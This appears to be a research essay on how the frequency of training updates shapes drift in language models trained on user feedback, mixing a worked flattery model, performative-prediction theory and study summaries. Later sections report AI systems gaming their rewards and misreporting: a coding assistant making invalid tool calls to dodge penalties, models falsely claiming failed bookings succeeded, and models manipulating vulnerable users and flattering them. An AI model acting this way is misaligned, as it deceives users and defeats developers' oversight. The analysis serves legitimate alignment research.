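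Human feedback is also noisier than a checker's output. In Song and colleagues' model, noise raises the stability boundary because random variation keeps successive updates from moving in one direction. Training on noisy feedback might therefore tolerate more lag than training on mathematics, but developers usually respond to noise with larger batches, which would remove this protection.

In Song and colleagues' model, a batch thirty times larger would reduce the noise and the stable value of Sη by a factor of about 5.5 (√30). The batch-size rule for Adam from Hilton and colleagues would also multiply the learning rate by 5.5. Together, these changes would lower the limit on S by a factor of about thirty for a study that took several updates on data from one frozen model. A single update per round would avoid the problem, since the lag would be zero. This is only a prediction, because Song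 and colleagues used the same batch size in all their runs.

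## Why would a rarely updated model drift along a different path?

Even if a batched run never collapses, it can end up far from where a run with frequent updates would be after the same number of episodes. How fast a model learns a behaviour depends on how often it already shows that behaviour. A rarely updated model learns from data in which that frequency is out of date, so it can drift too slowly or much too fast.

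### Three schedules, starting from 1%

The flattery example is simple enough to solve. Its numbers are chosen for convenience, and it does not model a real product. As before, p is the rate of flattery, θ is the parameter that controls it, and a flattering answer earns Δ more than an accurate one. The learning rate per episode times Δ is 0.1.

If the trainer uses the reward for an accurate answer as its baseline, accurate answers have no effect, and each flattering answer raises θ by 0.1(1 − p). A share p of the answers flatter, so the expected change in θ per episode is

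0.1 · p(1 − p).

A batch of n episodes moves θ by n times this amount, with p fixed at the rate of the model that users talked to. (If the trainer averaged over the batch without raising the learning rate, one large batch would hardly move θ.) Each schedule below uses 1,000 episodes and starts at p = 1%, where θ = −4.60.

With one batch, θ rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, and the model ends up flattering 2.6% of the time.

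With ten batches of 100, the first batch adds 0.099 to θ, which raises p to 1.10%. The second batch comes from this slightly more flattering model and adds 0.109. By the tenth batch, p has reached 4.9%, so that batch adds 0.46 and raises p to its final value of 7.5%.

With an update after every episode, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous. Solving dθ/dt = 0.1 · p(1 − p), where t counts episodes, gives

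2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ) = constant + 0.1t.

The left side starts at −108.2, so after 1,000 episodes it is −8.2. That corresponds to θ of about −1.6 and a flattery rate of about 16%.

| Schedule | Flattering answers users see | Final θ | Final rate of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 1,000 | 10 | −3.6 | 2.6% |
| Ten batches of 100 | 21 | −2.5 | 7.5% |
| Update after every episode | 31 | −1.6 | 16% |

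The users and their tastes are the same in every row. In the bottom row, each rewarded answer makes flattery slightly more common, so the next episodes contain more flattery to reward. The batched run never collects the extra 21 flattering answers because its model doesn't change until the end. Running a hundred times as many episodes at a hundredth of the learning rate would give almost the same final rates.

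This feedback makes flattery increase faster over time in the frequent-update run. The rate reaches 16% at episode 1,000 and 50% only about 80 episodes later. Small differences in the starting rate also matter more with frequent updates. If the model flatters 2% of the time at first, updating after every episode raises the rate to 97% by episode 1,000, while updating in one batch raises it to 13%.

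The calculation uses expected updates, so it leaves out random variation. In a real run with frequent updates, a few early flattering answers would bring the takeoff forward, and a long stretch without any would delay it, typically by a couple of hundred episodes. At episode 1,000, the rate of flattering answers could be above 90% in one such run and below 5% in another. A single batch would usually contain between 7 and 13 flattering answers, which puts the final rate between about 2% and 3.5%. Batched runs therefore vary less, but repeating them would not reveal that their result is wrong.

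### Old data or a large step?

The trainer could split the single large step into 1,000 small ones on the same stored answers. Without importance weights, the run would still end near 2.6%, because flattery would still make up 1% of the data at every step.

With exact importance weights, each stored flattering answer counts p/0.01 times as much as it did at the start. The expected push becomes 0.1 · p(1 − p), the same as in the frequent-update run, and the model reaches 16%. Reweighted old data cause no systematic error here because users would have reacted to later models in the same way.

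The repair is fragile, though. It makes ten flattering answers count as 31, and it can't work if the batch contains no flattering answers. PPO-style clipping would also remove most of the push once flattery reached 1.2%.

### Starting from 50%

The factor p(1 − p) has its maximum, 0.25, at p = 50%. From there, one batch of 1,000 episodes raises θ from 0 to 25, and the model then gives an accurate answer about once in 72 billion attempts.

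With an update after every episode, learning slows as accurate answers become rare, because there are fewer of them to compare with the flattering ones. θ reaches about 4.5, a flattery rate of 98.9%. With ten batches of 100, θ ends at about 4.7, a rate of 99.1%.

A short test might barely distinguish these models, since they nearly always flatter. Suppose the developer notices the problem and reverses the reward, so that accurate answers earn Δ more. Updating after every episode would bring flattery back to 50% in another 1,000 episodes from θ = 4.5, but would take about 720 billion episodes from θ = 25, because that model almost never gives an accurate answer that the trainer could reward. In practice the developer would restore an old checkpoint or train on written examples. Even so, the batched model would give a badly misleading result in a laboratory study of how easily feedback can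 undo drift.

Whether one batch produces too little or too much drift depends on the starting point. With these settings, it produces too little if flattery starts below about 7.4% and too much if it starts above that. The same batched run can also make both errors in turn. The next table continues the run that started at 1%:

| Episodes | Rate with an update after every episode | Rate with batches of 1,000 |
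|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 98.8% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 99.5% | 99.999999% |

Over the first two batches, the rarely updated model falls behind one that is updated often. The third batch comes from a model that flatters 26% of the time, close to the rate at which learning is fastest, and the trainer applies that learning speed to the whole batch.

The overshoot would normally be smaller in a language model because Adam limits how far one step can move each parameter. θ wouldn't jump by 25 unless the learning rate were enormously higher. But any single step large enough to replace thirty updates still risks overshooting, because it keeps the initial rate of change after smaller updates would have slowed down.

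### Models that change their own data

The example describes one behaviour with one parameter. Performative prediction offers more general results on when two deployment schedules end in the same place.

After a developer deploys a model with parameters θ, new data come from a distribution D(θ). The sensitivity s limits how strongly the data respond to the model:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s · ‖θ − θ′‖.

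W₁, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. At s = 0 the model has no influence on its data, as in ordinary supervised learning.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it produces. If ℓ is the loss and z a data point, the stable parameters θ* satisfy

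θ* ∈ argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model back.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with their traffic forecast, for a single route. Let x be 1 on a rainy day and 0 on a dry one, and let f(x) be the forecast. The actual travel time is

y = μ + w · x − s · (f(x) − μ),

where μ is the usual time and w is the delay that rain would cause if nobody reacted to the forecast.

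Suppose μ is 30 minutes, w is 10 minutes and s is 0.25. If the forecast for a rainy day is 40 minutes, enough drivers stay home that the trip takes 37.5. A model retrained on that result forecasts 37.5, so some drivers return and the trip takes about 38.1. Further retraining settles at 38, where the forecast matches the actual trip time. The stable delay for rain is w/(1 + s), or 8 minutes.

Flattery reinforces itself, unlike the travel forecast, which partly defeats itself. A second example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues is closer to flattery. The model estimates an average, and the true average rises with the estimate θ, according to the formula μ + sθ. With μ = 10 and s = 0.6, the stable estimate is μ/(1 − s) = 25, compared with 10 if the model had no influence.

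A stable model isn't necessarily good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it. Another model might do better on the data it would produce, but the developer can't find out without deploying that model.

### Two schedules with one destination

Greedy deploy replaces the served model after every update, while lazy deploy replaces it only after many updates. In the second example, an extreme form of lazy deploy fits the current data completely each time. Starting from 10, its estimates go to 16, 19.6 and 21.8, then approach 25. Greedy deploy moves the estimate by a small multiple of 10 + 0.6θ − θ. This is zero only at 25, so greedy deploy can also settle only there.

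Both schedules stop under the same condition, which is that the model's own data give it no reason to move. They must therefore reach the same place if only one such point exists and both schedules converge. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this under the following conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, like a bowl with no flat parts.
- The loss is smooth. Its gradient changes by at most β times as much as the parameters or the data do.
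- The noise in the gradients is bounded.
- The sensitivity s is below γ/β.

The last condition keeps the model's effect on its data small enough for retraining to converge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if a developer fully retrains two different models, each on the data it produces, the distance between the results is at most sβ/γ times the original distance. When this factor is below 1, repeated retraining brings all starting points together, so there can be only one stable model. In the example with the average, β = γ = 1 and the factor is 0.6.

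Under greedy deploy, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, if the step size shrinks at about the same rate. Under lazy deploy, the number of samples between deployments must grow at least as fast as k^α, for some positive α, and the squared distance then falls roughly as 1/k^α.

Lazy deploy can therefore save deployments at the cost of more data. To bring the squared distance down to 0.0001, greedy deploy needs on the order of 10,000 deployments and 10,000 samples. With α = 2, lazy deploy needs on the order of 100 deployments and a million samples. (Both estimates leave out constants that depend on the problem.)

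According to the error bounds, greedy deploy should converge faster when the feedback is weak, and lazy deploy when it is close to the limit. Simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed the same pattern.

These results only cover where a model eventually settles. A study with a few large batches could find that point correctly but be wrong about how a product's model behaves in every month before it. The schedules in the proofs also differ from commercial practice. With a fixed update interval and a constant learning rate, a product's model would keep fluctuating around the stable model instead of settling on it.

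The guarantee disappears when feedback is too strong, and retraining may then cycle or diverge. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that just above the limit, finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even for a simple quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model.

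*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) argues that real systems often break the condition on sensitivity. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, a tiny change in a prediction can change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome. The data then change abruptly, and there may be no single stable model.

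Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. For convex losses, some mixture is always stable on average, and their method finds it in roughly d · log(1/e) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and e is the acceptable error. For small models, this is a great improvement on earlier methods, but a language model with billions of parameters would need billions of deployments.

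### Different leftover errors without convexity

Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so analyzing them requires a weaker standard. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) uses one that requires only that the average gradient be close to zero on the data the model itself produces. Its results don't require s to be below γ/β, but they require a smooth loss that is either bounded or not too sensitive to changes in the data. The result for lazy deploy also assumes a limit on the size of individual gradients.

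They find that the two schedules have different limits on the error that remains after long training. If σ is the noise in a single gradient, the squared size of the average gradient stays within a limit of order

- σs + s² for greedy deploy
- s² for lazy deploy, as the number of steps between deployments grows.

If s = 0.1 and σ = 1, these are about 0.1 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. Under greedy deploy, each noisy step immediately changes the data for the next one. Lazy deploy averages out much of the noise before users see a new model, and the part of its error limit that comes from noise shrinks with the square root of the number of steps per deployment. A frequently updated product could get a similar benefit from larger batches, because greedy deploy with noise-free gradients also has a limit of order s².

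In a test with a small neural network that filtered spam, lazy deploy did better relative to greedy deploy when the simulated spammers adapted more strongly. But greedy deploy's error barely changed over the range of adaptation strengths Li and Wai first tried, so the experiment only partly supports the formula.

A small gradient is also weak evidence of which behaviour a model has learned. In the flattery example, the gradient is Δ · p(1 − p), which is about 0.01Δ whether the model flatters 1% or 99% of the time. The model would pass the same test of near-stability in either case, so Li and Wai's limits don't rule out frequent and rare updates leading to opposite behaviour.

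### Do the guarantees carry over to language models?

In the flattery example, the schedules diverge widely even though users' tastes never change. User adaptation isn't necessary for batching to change the path.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which might seem to restore a single destination. In the flattery example, a standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by a strength b) changes the expected push per episode to

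0.1 · p(1 − p) · [1 − (b/Δ)(θ − θ₀)],

where θ₀ is the starting value. The push is zero when θ = θ₀ + Δ/b. If the model starts at 50% and Δ/b is 3, the destination is θ = 3, or 95% flattery. A frequent-update run approaches this point and stays near it.

One large batch still moves the model to θ = 25, because the penalty is zero at the start. The penalty should then pull the model back, but its gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p), which is now about 10⁻¹¹, so the model is stuck in practice even though only one true resting point exists. Strong convexity rules out flat regions like this one, which is why the guarantee depends on it.

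#### Users who adapt slowly

The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, no matter how long users have had it or what they used before. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) distinguishes slow deployment, in which people adapt to a model before the developer replaces it, from rapid deployment, in which they don't.

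Suppose users take a month to get used to a more flattering assistant. If the developer updates it every five hours, their reactions reflect a mixture of many earlier versions. With updates every three months, most of the feedback comes from people who are fully used to one version. The feedback would differ between the two schedules even if the models gave identical answers. Feedback from a laboratory study, where paid raters see each model for an hour, would differ from both.

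People's needs also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* represents this by drawing part of the data from an outside source that shifts over time, so the stable model moves too. The proven limit on accumulated error is worse for greedy deploy than for lazy deploy, but the paper leaves open whether greedy deploy performs worse or the proof is too loose. Its version of greedy deploy uses steps that keep shrinking, which makes a moving target harder to follow. A product with a constant learning rate wouldn't have this problem.

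#### More than one place to settle

If users' preferences follow the model, there can be many stable outcomes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a generative model that retrains on the outputs its users pick, while users gradually come to prefer whatever the model produces most. When the model trains only on these picks, any type of output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage.

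In a test with an image generator and simulated users, about 10% of the images showed aeroplanes at first. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, that share rose above 95% within 20 rounds. The model moved towards cats instead when the users initially preferred cats.

Wei and colleagues' result suggests how batching could change the final outcome as well as the path, although they didn't vary how often the model was updated. Suppose users like flattery until it makes up 60% of answers, then find it excessive, but come to expect it and miss it when it's absent if it passes 90%. A model that starts at 50% and is updated often would rise to 60% and stop there. A single large update could carry the same model past 90%, where user feedback would push it higher. More feedback of the same kind would then never bring it back to 60%.

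Data from outside the loop can remove this dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that if each round mixes in enough fixed reference data, the model and its users always reach the same outcome, wherever they start. With the settings of the image experiment, the proof holds only if user-picked images make up at most about one part in ten billion of the training data. But in the experiment, a share of 10% was low enough to keep the ten types of image close to equally common, whichever type users had preferred at the start. A product that trains on a large fixed dataset alongside its live feedback may therefore be easier to imitate with a few large batches than one that learns from live feedback alone.

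## What have experiments shown about update frequency and drift?

Experiments show that refreshing the training data matters a lot for performance, though the exact interval often makes little difference. They provide much less evidence about harmful drift, because the studies discussed here that varied the interval measured performance, while those that found harmful drift each used a single schedule.

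### Refreshing the data every 1, 10 or 100 updates

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared several intervals directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This method learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The loss for a pair is

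−log σ(β · m), with m = log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)].

Here y₊ is the chosen response, y₋ the rejected one, π_ref a reference model and σ the logistic function. The margin m measures how much more the trained model favours y₊ over y₋ than the reference model does. The constant β sets how quickly the loss flattens as the margin grows.

In the offline run, the original model wrote all the responses before training began. In the other runs, the system replaced the generating model every 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates. One set of runs used mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. The other used real users' opening messages to ChatGPT, and a reward model chose the best and worst of several responses.

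The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and win rates on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general instructions:

| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable | Too unstable |
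| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| 5 | Not reported | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |

Scores fell mainly when the data was never refreshed. They were 5 points lower on Math500 and about 30 points lower on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4 judge than when the data was refreshed after every update. Refreshing every 100 updates eliminated the whole loss on Math500, and refreshing every 10 eliminated about 95% of the loss on AlpacaEval. The remaining differences show no clear trend, since refreshing every 5 updates did slightly worse than refreshing every 10.

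The instruction scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which the researchers picked using a separate set of prompts, so a run that later got worse could still have a good score. The scores also don't show how the models' behavior changed during training.

### Why did an interval of 100 do no harm in mathematics?

Song and colleagues' Llama models, trained with GRPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, collapsed after 32 updates, at intervals as short as 8. The mathematics run used the same learning rate with an interval of 100, so its product of interval and learning rate was 10⁻⁴, about twelve times that of the Llama runs that collapsed at an interval of 8.

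DPO compares two given responses instead of estimating an average over the current policy's responses, so it can use pairs from any model. But a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

DPO also pushes less on a pair as its margin m grows, because the push is proportional to β · σ(−βm). By the time the margin reaches 30, the push has fallen to about a tenth of its initial size with β = 0.1, as in the mathematics runs, but only to about 85% with β = 0.01, as in the instruction runs.

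The optimiser settings also differed. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, which was 10⁻⁴ for mathematics and 10⁻⁸ for instructions. If a parameter's gradient stays at 10⁻⁵, the first setting gives a step of about 9% of the learning rate, and the second gives nearly 100%. Parameters could therefore change at very different speeds in two runs with the same learning rate. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a larger constant made sudden failures less common but slowed learning.

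The mathematics runs had both brakes and replaced the reference model whenever they replaced the generating model. The instruction runs had neither brake at that strength and kept the original reference model. The instruction runs also used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so waiting 100 batches between refreshes would have meant going through the prompts about three times.

The experiments differ in too many ways for the failure at an interval of 100 to show that preference feedback tolerates less staleness than mathematics. The success in mathematics also doesn't show that GRPO would have avoided that failure, because Lanchantin and colleagues used GRPO only with fresh data.

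### Changes that the scores hide

On the instruction task, responses grew longer during training because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. In some mathematics runs with a fixed reference model, responses became shorter, even though they were always fresh. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so training favoured short answers until they became too short and the reward on held-out problems fell.

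The entropy of the model's token choices also fell sharply during mathematics training in every run except the offline one. But the offline model could have lost just as much variety without affecting the measurement, because the researchers measured entropy on the responses in the training data, which in that run all came from the original model.

The same problem would affect any batched run whose developers monitor only their logs. The logs come from the model that users talked to, so developers can't use them to see how training has changed the next version.

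### Online feedback against periodic retraining

Human feedback can also become stale inside a reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model. They collected choices between pairs of responses to up to 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, made the choices in place of people.

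Their three basic schedules were:

- **Offline:** The original model writes all the pairs. The researchers fit a reward model to the choices, then train the language model against it.
- **Periodic:** Every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, they train a new language model and use it to write the next pairs.
- **Online:** Both the reward model and the language model change a little after every batch.

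The periodic schedule would refresh the data about eight times over 200,000 choices. The periodic and online schedules both did much better than the offline one. A fourth version, which also asked for choices that would reduce the reward model's uncertainty, did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched what offline training achieved with 200,000.

The offline language model trained on its own latest responses, and only the choices used to train its reward model were old. Its poor result therefore shows that stale feedback can limit a model's performance even when the responses it trains on are fresh.

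The comparison doesn't isolate the update interval, though. For each prompt, the online method generated sixteen responses and trained partly on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest, while the offline and periodic methods used random pairs. The online method also needed a reward model to do well. Without one, the best result was only somewhat better than offline training.

The periodic schedule also poorly represents a product that keeps updating the same weights. At each update, Asghari and colleagues restarted both models from their initial weights and trained them on all the choices so far. Drift could therefore build up in the data but not in the weights, as with Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

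### Frequent updates can fail too

In these experiments, the performance of earlier online methods rose at first, then dropped suddenly after a number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the drop, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than the method the researchers eventually adopted.

Their fix adds a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for each response. The original signal is a response's chance of winning minus one half. If the reward model estimates that response A has a 70% chance of beating response B, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2. With a nudge of 0.05, A would get +0.25 and B would get −0.15.

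When responses come from the current policy, adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change the average update, which is why trainers can subtract a baseline. But here the system chose each token from the model's five most likely options, so adding a positive amount makes likely tokens more likely on average. This may counteract updates that would otherwise spread probability over unlikely text. This is one possible explanation, and the paper doesn't test it.

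Staleness is one cause of instability, but the failure happened with fresh data, so a developer can't rule out a collapse just by updating after every batch.

All the versions also kept the language model close to a running average of its recent weights. This limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can drift over many updates.

If frequent updates let a model learn more from each choice, they could also help it learn more from choices that reward flattery. These results can't show whether that happens, because Asghari and colleagues measured only how often the simulated rater preferred the trained model to the original. That rater also supplied the training feedback, so a model that exploited its quirks would have counted as better.

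### Manipulation within a few rounds

Harmful drift can appear quickly when users reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. They tested four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted support for harmful habits such as gambling or drug use.
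- **Booking:** The assistant tried to book a ticket or table, but the booking tool always failed.
- **Advice:** Users wondered whether to try something risky.
- **Politics:** Users asked questions that revealed their views.

The original model behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage harmful habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and leave out the drawbacks of risky choices. The original model already tended to agree with users' political views, and the trained model would endorse even extreme ones.

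Most runs used 160 starting situations per environment in each round, with one conversation for each. Another language model rated the assistant's replies as the user might. Of each 160 conversations, the ten rated highest became positive examples and the ten rated lowest became negative ones. The assistant then trained on these examples for one pass in batches of 16, and the updated version produced the next round's conversations. These small, frequent rounds kept training nearly on-policy, with little time for the data to become stale, but they didn't prevent the manipulation.

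This way of choosing examples may help explain the speed. Suppose 1% of conversations contain flattery and users rate those conversations highest. They would all fall in the top sixteenth and make up 16% of the positive examples. A round of 160 conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of containing no flattery, but if any appeared, it would make up a much larger share of the positive examples than of the conversations.

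Williams and colleagues don't report a comparison of round sizes or update frequencies. Their learning rate also fell by 10% after each round, so the sum of the learning rates could never exceed ten times the first one. Splitting the same conversations into twice as many rounds would make the learning rate fall twice as fast per conversation, so a comparison that kept this schedule couldn't separate the effect of more frequent updates from that of smaller steps.

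The main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. An earlier version that imitated the best conversations had similar results but learned more slowly and less reliably. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in larger models (Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters).

### Drift that reaches only a few users

The therapy experiments also tested a mix of users in which most gave sensible feedback and a minority, described in the model's notes as gullible or dependent, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

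The model learned to tell exploitable users from others even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model picked up the harmful behaviour faster in this version than when the notes described users as gullible. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to judge from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

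A batched run could easily miss this kind of drift. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and the original model encourages a harmful habit in 1% of its conversations with them. A log of 100,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples, far fewer than a frequent-update run would collect as the behaviour spread.

Standard benchmarks could also miss harmful drift. When Williams and colleagues tested for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were exploitable. A study that compares update schedules by average benchmark scores might therefore fail to detect drift under any of them.

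Filtering the training data helped in some cases but could also change the form of the drift. When another model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked. Instead, it discouraged users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

We can learn only a limited amount about real products from these experiments because the users were simulated. Their tastes never changed, the booking tool never worked, and in the advice conversations a risky choice always led to a good experience. The results show that a model can learn to manipulate users in a few small rounds, but not how long it would take with real users.

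### Exploits and sycophancy in live products

Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, is an example of drift with real users and short update cycles. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways it learned to exploit its reward.

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands known as tool calls. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

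Examples with broken tool calls were discarded, so they contributed no gradient. Training still encouraged broken calls, probably because it made failed attempts with valid calls less likely, and some of the lost probability shifted to broken calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage Composer from asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

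A developer might have learned less about either exploit from a single large batch. The log would omit the examples that showed the first problem, and one update would provide only a before-and-after comparison for the second, not a trend. Cursor's short cycle provided many readings of the edit rate, but it also gave Composer many opportunities to learn the exploit. The post doesn't include the number of updates that passed before anyone noticed.

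Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than simulated tasks do, because people notice when a tool doesn't help them. They treat each exploit as a bug report. This works when users can see the failure and have a reason to complain, but less well for flattery, which they may enjoy, or false claims that they can't check.

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is an example involving infrequent updates. According to OpenAI, it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since the previous May, or roughly one every two or three months. The new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update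 within days.

The episode shows that one update can cause an obvious change in behaviour and still pass a developer's usual tests. OpenAI altered several things at once, so the episode doesn't show whether smaller updates would have prevented the change. With the same reward, frequent updates might have reached the same behaviour more gradually, which could have made it easier to stop or harder to notice.

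### The same feedback can move values by different amounts

To compare drift under two schedules, researchers need a way to measure a model's values during training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, developed one based on the positions a model takes on disputed topics. They drew 550 prompts on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, and rephrased them as questions where necessary. They collected five answers to each question at many points in training, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases and agreed with GPT-4o's judgements 92% of the time.

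Their measure of drift is the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints:

M = v_later(stance) − v_earlier(stance).

A second measure, drift time, is the share of training completed before the stance nears its highest or lowest level. Together, the two measures distinguish a large, early change from one that builds up slowly.

Most of the drift came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in only 9% of the training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

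Further training on two standard sets of preference data had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, though support on climate change rose by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually differed more in style than in values.

They tested this explanation with 9,453 prompts, each paired with one supportive and one opposing answer. When the supportive answer was always the chosen one, the three training methods moved the Llama model's support on immigration by very different amounts:

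| Method | Change in probability of support |
|---|---|
| DPO | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.15 |
| PPO | 0.00 |

DPO had a strong effect when the model already leaned towards the chosen stance, but only partly shifted it towards a stance it rarely took. This resembles the flattery example, where the speed of learning depends on how common the behaviour already is. But the cause is different here, because the pairs were fixed in advance and didn't become more common as the model changed.

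PPO may have drifted less because it was the only one of the three methods that trained on the model's own new responses, or because it had a penalty for moving away from the original model. A smaller penalty did allow more drift, but the comparison can't separate the two causes.

The results show why a failure to find drift is hard to interpret. The feedback may contain little contrast in values, or the training method may prevent the model from changing. In either case, runs with frequent and batched updates could look equally stable, and the similarity would not be evidence about a product with different feedback or a different training method.

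### Do fresh data limit side effects?

Separate research suggests that on-policy training changes a model less outside the task it is learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared online reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. At similar performance on a new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot was closely related to how far its responses on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper argues that on-policy training favours solutions close to the original model because it can reinforce only responses that the model already gives.

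Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They attributed the benefit to on-policy data rather than to a penalty for moving away from the original model, and suggested that approximately on-policy data could provide much of the same benefit. If so, refreshing the data occasionally during a run might avoid many of the side effects of never refreshing them.

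These studies compare reinforcement learning with imitation of fixed examples and measure lost abilities, but they don't compare frequent updates with rare ones. A batched run that takes one step on a frozen model's responses is also on-policy, even if the step is very large. When users keep rewarding more flattery, there may be no nearby solution at which the model would stop changing.

Fresh data don't guarantee small side effects either. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the responses after every update in each of the runs below, but training on instructions alone cut the model's mathematics score by 12 points. The table also shows how the order of training affected the result:

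| Training data | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Instructions only | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Mathematics, then instructions | 33.3% | 78.8% |
| Instructions, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9% |
| Both mixed together | 57.3% | 65.6% |

The model trained on mathematics and then on instructions lost all its gains in mathematics during the second stage. Mixing the two kinds of data preserved nearly all of them. The runs also differed in their settings and amounts of data, so the order of training may not explain the whole difference.

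Batching could also change the outcome by mixing feedback from different periods. A frequently updated product learns from feedback in the order it arrives. If its users mostly ask for help with code in spring and for personal advice in summer, the summer updates could erase some of what the model learned in spring. A batched run that shuffles six months of feedback would train on both together and might keep both skills. If so, it would show less forgetting than the product, even with the same users and feedback.

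Developers can also limit side effects directly. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* trains on logged responses and penalizes the new model when its word probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty applies at each point in the logged text, so it restrains the new model in situations that the original produced, but it doesn't directly cover new situations that arise once the updated model writes its own responses.

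## How can a laboratory study batch its updates and still predict deployment?

A laboratory study can batch its updates if it also measures how much the batching changes the result. Researchers can measure this by running several update schedules on the same feedback and checking whether the drift approaches a single value as updates become more frequent. Nobody seems to have published a protocol for doing this with harmful drift, so the design below is reasoned from the evidence. Its predicted rates come from the one-parameter flattery example, not from a trained language model.

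### One budget, three schedules

Suppose researchers can run 12,800 episodes with simulated users, the number of starting situations in the booking environment of Williams and colleagues. The researchers could replace the served model after every 64, 640 or 6,400 episodes, for a total of 200, 20 or 2 redeployments.

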